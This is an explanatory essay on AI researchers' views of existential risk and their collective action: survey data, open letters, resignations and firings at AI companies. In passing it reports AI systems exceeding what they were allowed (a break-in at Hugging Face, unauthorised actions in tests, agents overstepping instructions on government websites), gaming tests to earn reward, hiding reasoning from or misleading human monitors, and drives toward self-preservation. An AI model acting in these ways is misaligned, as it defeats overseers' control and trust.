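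Gates's talk doesn't fit the objection well, since it was about alignment and existential risk throughout and still came near the top. But participants probably knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, so they may have rated the talk more kindly. The readings also came from writers with different standing among researchers. A better test would attribute the same text to a famous machine learning researcher for some participants and to an unknown philosopher for others. In the experiments on the general public, changing the stated source made little difference, but researchers may care more about a speaker's standing in their own field.

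### AI as a tool or an agent

Field surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table shows six of them. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

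| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
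| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

People who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think that we could turn them off and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. These are only tendencies, and many people fit neither description neatly. If 77% want researchers to be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least 20% hold both views.

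The objection that AGI is too far away has probably lost force since Field's survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews set a lower bar, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Even so, a message that mostly argues that powerful AI is possible may now address an objection that many researchers have dropped. Researchers who believe that people will stay in control need a different argument.

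Many of the experts hardly knew the standard arguments. For example, 63% had never heard of or knew only the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence that learning the term changes people's views is fairly weak. People who knew the term better were less likely to think we can always turn AI off, but the correlation was −.30, so familiarity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity had no clear relation to whether people thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and worry, so including them could have produced part of the correlation. People who already worry about AI are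 also more likely to read about it.

Field then randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. One was an excerpt about the alignment problem by Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was the computer scientist Bill Joy's old warning about new technologies, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control text was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

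Experts found Russell's excerpt the most plausible, but none of the texts had a clear effect on their beliefs, though concern rose slightly overall. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some experts objected in writing to the texts' methods. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

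### A lecture at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares of MIRI co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience also asked questions.

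*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the anonymous answers 89 people gave before and after the event. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after. People less familiar with the arguments were more likely to raise their estimates.

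| How much they had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% |

In the last row, none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, but only two lowered them, which is weak evidence that experts see flaws in the argument. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who had heard a great deal, there would be about a one in twelve chance that nobody in a group of ten did so. These ten people also weren't necessarily AI researchers, because the question was about their knowledge of arguments for existential risk. A well-read novelist could have chosen "expert level", while an engineer who builds chatbots could have chosen "a little".

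Familiar arguments may have less effect the second time, which is a reason to give researchers who already know the case new evidence instead of another introduction. But the study had no control group, and the speaker helped to run it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title, and began with a median estimate of around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, so the study can't show how sceptical engineers would have responded.

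### How researchers differ from the public

No study described here has tested the same randomly assigned warnings on both AI researchers and the general public. The table compares separate studies, so the differences it shows between the two groups may not be real.

| Feature of the message | The public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete evidence | The Hugging Face break-in made catastrophe seem more believable in focus groups | Lack of evidence was a recurring complaint |
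| Fear | Fear appeals, mostly about health, had a modest persuasive effect on average | Participants disliked an emphasis on fear |
| Expert authority | Expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' polls, and conservatives doubted company executives | Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers |
| Technical detail | Technical arguments raised estimates of the risk less than familiar ones | Participants preferred technical texts |

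Researchers and the public may differ less in their response to fear than these results suggest. Studies of the public mostly measured changes in attitudes, intentions or behaviour, whereas Gates and Burns measured how much researchers liked the texts. A researcher can dislike a frightening text and still be more worried after reading it, just as many people dislike health warnings that nevertheless influence them.

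The public and researchers both respond well to concrete evidence, but one real incident seemed to be enough for the public, while researchers often ask for a mechanism they can check. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from September 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in computer science and microbiology, questioned whether AI could build a deadly virus, because a single mistake in the sequence, temperature or order of steps can ruin the process. A leaflet that says "AI could design a plague" may be vivid enough for a general reader, but a biologist will want an explanation of how AI could do it.

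*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 with British public surveys from 2023 that asked similar questions. Researchers and the public picked the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more on the benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

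Other surveys show a similar gap. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). O'Donovan and colleagues summarise research by Bao and others in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public. A message that calls AI useless or simply harmful would therefore contradict what most researchers believe, while one that accepts the benefits and still asks for precautions would not.

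When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their biggest worry, 3.4% wrote about existential risk. Adding related answers about alignment, human disempowerment, advanced AI and general safety brings the total to at most 12%. The most common single worry was malicious use, at 10.6%. More researchers named hype (5.1%) than existential risk, and those who did may well see a warning about superintelligence as an example of hype. Like the public, researchers can think catastrophe is possible without it being their biggest worry.

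The two groups also trust different institutions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers with a 2018 survey of Americans. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to manage AI in the public interest, and little trust in national militaries. The American public trusted the US military about as much as university researchers. A retired general might therefore be a better messenger for voters than for engineers. But trusting an institution to manage AI is different from believing its warnings, and the researchers came from many countries, while the public sample was American.

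A survey as large as AI Impacts' most recent one, with 1,580 researchers, could test messages properly. It could randomly assign each researcher one of four texts, so that about 395 read each text. It could also give the same texts to members of the public, and ask everyone whether they would sign an open letter. Groups of 395 researchers would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points between any two texts.

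### Whether misbehaving models have changed researchers' minds

Researchers asked for empirical evidence in 2022, and they now have much more of it. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, other companies disclosed similar incidents. If researchers' doubts came mainly from a lack of evidence, their concern should have risen.

The best surveys are too old to show researchers' current views. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announced results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio reports that their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

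That doubling exaggerates the change, since the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. In 2024, 51% of researchers gave an estimate of at least 10%. In 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question.

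Most of the increase in researchers' support for AI safety research came before chatbots existed in their current form, so recent AI misbehaviour can't explain it. In 2016, 47% of researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The share was 68% in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, and in 2024, 72% told AI Impacts that they wanted more safety research. The surveys used different samples and questions.

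Researchers seem to change their forecasts when AI improves. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time of ChatGPT's release, the median year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2059 to 2047. But expecting AI sooner doesn't necessarily make people think it is much more dangerous. In the 2024 survey the date moved forward again, to 2042, and researchers were still evenly split on the pace of development, with 34% wanting it faster over the next five years and 34% wanting it slower.

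The Cybernews poll is the only survey of researchers described here that took place after the summer incidents. In it, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which seems to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop that development.

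Those figures suggest more concern than researchers expressed ten years earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed researchers about the intelligence explosion, the argument that AI could set off a runaway acceleration in technology by improving itself. Half thought the argument was unlikely to be right, and 29% thought it likely. But the two surveys used quite different questions. Cybernews also had only 103 respondents, so each of its percentages could be wrong by about 10 points even if the sample were random, and it had no earlier poll to compare its results with.

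Interviews with staff at AI companies sound more alarming. The nonprofit Palisade Research published 12 in September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. Nanda called his own figure absurdly high, but about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave at least 10% when asked a slightly broader question.

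The simplest way to find out whether the incidents changed people's views would be to repeat an earlier survey. In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report. Its forecasting programme surveys experts, experienced forecasters and the public. Asking the same people the same question now would show how far each group's views have moved since just before the Hugging Face break-in, though other news could also have affected their answers.

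### Why knowing more could raise or lower concern

Training AI models could make people more worried, because they see how hard it is to control what a model learns, or less worried, because they see models fail at simple tasks and may have ideas for fixing the faults. Knowledge of another field can matter too, as Xing's doubts about the virus show. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, because they see the untidy work behind it. If that is true of AI, a confident prediction of either doom or safety may sound naive to the people building the systems.

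Comparisons between researchers and the public can't easily separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of who chooses to work on it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 machine learning students think AI will probably cause a catastrophe. If half of those 200 leave the field for that reason and everyone else stays, 100 of the remaining 900 will be worried. A survey would find that 11% of researchers were worried, compared with 20% of the original students, even though working in AI hadn't changed anybody's mind.

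Selection works the other way in safety teams, which attract worried people who want to reduce the danger. Nanda said he would leave his job if he didn't believe his work reduced it. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a fellowship on AI safety, so it's not surprising that they thought the risks were serious. Money may also affect opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. This could be because they are better informed, because of the kind of people who take those jobs, or because they have an interest in their employer's success.

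The survey results also depend on who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed that AI was an existential threat. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate concern. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust it is because of misunderstandings. Only about 10% of those invited took part in the 2024 survey, and it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

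A university could separate the effect of knowing about machine learning from the effect of choosing it as a career. If a machine learning course had more applicants than places, the university could choose students by lottery and ask all applicants for their views on AI risk before the course and a year later. Any later difference between those who won a place and those who didn't would probably come from the course, because chance alone decided who took it.

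## What makes researchers and engineers act together?

Staff at AI companies seem to get the clearest results when they ask one employer or executive for one specific thing. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's president reportedly dropped a $25 million political pledge after employees objected. Broad statements attract far more signatures but commit almost none of the signers to doing anything. The evidence all comes from case histories. Nobody has run a controlled test of which wording makes researchers sign, strike or resign, so the pattern could easily have other causes.

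### What researchers can do that the public can't

AI companies depend on a small number of researchers they would struggle to replace, which gives each researcher more leverage than a voter, who is one of millions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. The blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) argues that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave. Researchers also see how unreleased models behave, and they can refuse to build something instead of asking a legislator to ban it.

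In Riker and Ordeshook's formula, the chance that one person's act matters (p) is therefore much higher for a leading researcher than for a voter. The cost (C) is higher too, because many researchers lose shares if they leave before those shares vest, or become fully theirs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his equity vested, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

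Staff also have to keep their employer's secrets, and companies are good at catching those who don't. Astral Codex Ten reports that companies check how often each employee has opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over whether to leak it probably rereads it. Recruiters and junior engineers face the same rules but have much less bargaining power.

### How one signer can start or stop a cascade

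The sociologist Mark Granovetter pointed out in 1978 that people often wait to see how many others act before joining them. He called this number a person's "threshold" and showed that a tiny change in thresholds can determine whether a crowd forms.

Suppose ten engineers are deciding whether to sign an open letter. Ana will sign regardless of what the others do. Ben will sign once one colleague has, Chloe once two have, and so on up to Jan, who waits for nine. Ana signs, so Ben signs, then Chloe, and so on until all ten have signed.

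Now suppose Ben waits for two colleagues to sign first. Ana signs, but Ben and Chloe both need one more name, so nobody else signs. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet the letter has one signature instead of ten. An outsider might conclude that the engineers don't care, even though the other nine would have signed if enough colleagues had signed first.

A conditional pledge solves this problem. Each engineer privately tells an organiser how many colleagues must sign with them, and the organiser publishes the letter only when the list is long enough for everyone on it. With all ten on the list, each engineer has nine colleagues signing too, which is enough even for the cautious Ben.

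Anonymous signatures help by reducing the risk of signing. Ben might follow Ana at once if his manager couldn't see his name. But Chloe then has to trust that his signature is real, so the organiser has to verify it. Outsiders may also give an anonymous signature less weight than a famous name.

Two letters in 2026 used similar reasoning. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand," as quoted in The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*. In July, over 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he signed partly because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

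Employees had circulated the July letter privately before its release (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), so nobody had to be the only public signer. On 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of them might not have signed if they had to give their names. Granovetter's model counts every signature equally, but employees also care who has signed. Anthropic's chief executive signed, which probably reassured people there more than another anonymous colleague's signature would have.

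### Asilomar, missile defence and Project Maven

Scientists have tried to restrain dangerous or military work before. Three well-known attempts differed mainly in what the scientists asked for and who could grant it.

| Case | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists should postpone certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules | The pause largely held, and the US government adopted research guidelines in 1976 |
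| Missile defence, 1985–86 | Scientists should promise not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative | Thousands signed, but the programme continued |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should cancel a Pentagon contract and promise never to build warfare technology | Google let the contract expire and published principles for its use of AI |

In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. Some of these experiments might have created bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules matched to the danger. The field was small, most of its members depended on public funding, and the pause had an obvious way to end.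 AI companies have far more money at stake, and many of them are competing to finish first.

About 6,500 academic scientists and engineers signed the pledge to refuse missile defence money, including more than half of the faculty in the top 20 American physics departments. The pledge bound only those who signed it, and other researchers were happy to take the money. Signers who would never have applied for it gave up nothing. Congress gave the programme less than President Reagan requested. The pledge may have contributed by showing that many experts doubted the technology, though the programme's cost was another reason to spend less.

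Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* reports that Google then let the contract lapse. This is the strongest of the three cases for employee pressure, because the staff addressed the company that could grant their request. But the contract was small for Google, and the project continued with other companies. The employees changed Google's conduct for several years, until in 2025 it dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons.

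### Broad statements and binding demands about AI

Open letters about AI show the same difference between agreeing with a concern and accepting a constraint. The March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued and produced much more powerful systems.

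Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signers, according to techyes. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although none of them had signed the pause letter.

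| Statement | Signers | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000, mostly outside the leading companies | Stop training more powerful systems for six months | No leading company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of experts and executives | Make the risk a global priority | Wide publicity, but no obligation on anyone |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former employees | Let staff report risks without punishment | California required some of these protections in 2025 |
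| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 50,000 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | A proposed ban was still in committee in November 2026 |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | At least 80 prominent signers | Reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power" | Anthropic's shares began trading the next day |

The March 2023 pause letter and the May 2023 extinction statement are the clearest example of the trade-off. An executive could sign the extinction statement and continue training the next model, whereas the pause letter would have required him to stop. The statement still made it harder for politicians to dismiss extinction as a worry held only by outsiders, and it gave later campaigns a sentence to quote.

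The "right to warn" letter had the fewest signers and probably the most concrete result. Its signers explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, whereas many dangers from AI are not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism, to create anonymous reporting channels, and to protect people who went public after those channels failed. California's 2025 AI law required large developers to provide such a channel and protected some employees from retaliation. Other groups had also asked for these rules, so the law can't be credited to the letter alone.

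The Center for AI Safety reported that five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time supported the October 2025 statement. The statement attracted a great many signatures despite making a strong demand. This is consistent with the trade-off, because most signers didn't work at the companies that would have to comply and so risked little by signing. No head of a leading AI company signed.

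The November 2026 statement came from the Center for AI Safety too. Its signers argued that Anthropic warned of self-improving AI while racing to build it, and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company", as The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports. The signers included both people who wanted faster AI development and people who wanted it slowed, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. A shared opponent can evidently unite people who agree on little else. But the statement made no specific request of Anthropic, few of the company's staff could have signed it comfortably, and the company's share sale raised $81.3 billion.

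### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) falls between a general warning and a binding demand. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and could lose control of the results. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development deliberately, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

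In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing important signers. It avoided the word "pause", did not name the worst dangers, and asked only for preparation. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "softpedaling". He objected, for example, that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, so readers and signers might understand it differently.

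The wording allowed people with different views to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan would be better than panic in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes his comment and others like it. A government therefore can't take 1,000 signatures to mean that 1,000 employees want a slowdown.

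Signing was also easier at some companies than others. An early count, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the number of signers with LinkedIn estimates of staff numbers.

| Company | Signers | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's higher share may reflect greater concern, but its staff were also joining their chief executive in supporting a position the company had already taken. In June, Anthropic had said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause dangerous work. The estimates of staff numbers include people in sales and support, so the share among researchers was probably higher at all three companies.

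Organisers could have measured how much stronger wording reduces signing by sending half of these 26,000 or so employees a request for preparation and the other half a request for a slowdown now. If 4% had signed the first request, organisers could probably have detected a drop to about 3.3% for the second. They would have had to keep the two groups from comparing letters, which is unlikely to work inside one company.

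### Resignations and dismissals in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone, and that their safety work, though he didn't call it fake, was inadequate under such competitive pressure (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

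Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with much of this while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

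Their support made the resignation harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's complaint. But it probably didn't reveal much new concern, because Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the July letter and Anthropic had long let its staff talk about extinction.

Speaking to outsiders about the company's work was riskier at OpenAI. Around the start of October it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

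OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Korbak said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. That could happen whichever account is true, because staff who are unsure what they are allowed to say will tend to say less.

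The dismissals may also have made organising harder. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* who credited the three with central roles in the July letter. In Granovetter's threshold model, removing a few people who are willing to act when almost no one else has can prevent many others from ever acting.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, their two main worries were that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for human monitors. Some employees thought the companies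 could solve these problems, while others wanted training to stop.

The report is good evidence of a serious dispute, but it doesn't reliably show how many people are on each side. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones.

The employees' warnings did get politicians' attention. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. In February, when several insiders also issued warnings, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the subject got little attention in the White House or Congress. The Hugging Face incident and the November elections both came between the two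 reports, so politicians may have responded more because of the timing than because of the warnings themselves.

### What prompted people to speak

The July letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Marks also cited such incidents when he supported Coxon. That would fit researchers' preference for concrete evidence over speculation.

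But the incident can't be the whole explanation. The letter was about automated AI research, and Anthropic had made a similar argument a month earlier. One commentator who knows people at the companies thought attitudes had begun to change in June, as internal tests revealed more capable and persistent models. Some signers described the speed of progress as a shock. The researcher David Krueger guessed in Fortune (2026) that many had signed because of a general unease with several causes.

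If the organisers recorded when each person signed, they could test these explanations by checking whether signatures jumped after OpenAI's disclosure. A jump would suggest that the incident persuaded people to sign, or at least made them feel safer doing so.

### Whether companies changed course

Companies did slow some of their work after staff spoke out, but they usually had another reason to do so.

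| Company's step | Earlier pressure from staff | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August | The July letter | The model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training over the summer | The July letter | Their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests |
| OpenAI's president dropped a second $25 million donation in September | Objections from employees | Criticism from outside the company |
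| OpenAI paused training again on 28 September | The July letter and Coxon's resignation | Its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites |

Nolan writes that the summer pauses were partly a response to growing concern, including the July letter. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than Astra. In mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The word "pacing" was vague enough for over 1,000 people to sign up to it and for Anthropic to adopt it without stopping training.

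The best evidence that employees changed a decision is that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a pledged political donation. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules, and had pledged another $25 million. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, draws on internal messages and credits the staff with making him withdraw the pledge. Their request was specific, one person could grant it, and everyone could see whether he had. However, Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group kept the first donation and was spending on at least 48 congressional races.

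The February letter on military AI also made a specific request, but with less success. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees eventually signed it, asking both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement kept its restrictions in place, while critics thought it allowed broad military use, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A specific request is apparently not enough when a company can win a valuable contract by refusing it.

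### Staying, leaving or organising

Researchers who stay can see the evidence, argue with executives and refuse particular tasks. If everyone who worries about extinction resigns, the people who remain will be less worried on average, and the company may find it easier to take risks. Fried and Mills (2026) point out in *AI's rebellion phase* that any deal on safety between companies or governments would also need the cooperation of top scientists. The withdrawn donation suggests that executives sometimes listen to them.

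Coxon replied that this reasoning keeps everyone building. Each researcher stays because a less careful one might take the job, and each company continues because a less careful rival might win, so the race goes on even if most people in it would prefer to stop. A researcher with millions of dollars in unvested shares also has a strong incentive to believe that staying is the responsible choice. The three dismissed researchers had tried to improve safety from inside but lost their access anyway.

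Resigning has its own weakness, since a person can do it only once. Coxon's resignation got wide publicity but didn't stop Anthropic from training models. He urged other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions", which they could most naturally do together, before anyone has left.

Astral Codex Ten therefore recommends that employees organise. American law protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions, even without a formal union. Staff could demand outside audits, protection for whistleblowers or enough people on safety teams. Groups at two companies could also apply Granovetter's conditional pledge to a strike by agreeing to refuse the same work. For example, if OpenAI's managers argued that they had to build a harder-to-monitor model because Anthropic would, OpenAI's staff could ask whether Anthropic's staff would strike to stop Anthropic from building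 one.

The legal protection is weaker than it sounds. It generally excludes supervisors, including many senior researchers, and doesn't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that a strike over a purely political demand would lose protection and that an agreement between staff at two companies might be barely legal. It relies more on the argument that a company would hesitate to fire dozens of researchers it can't replace. Researchers would lose much of that leverage if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, as the July letter's signers feared.
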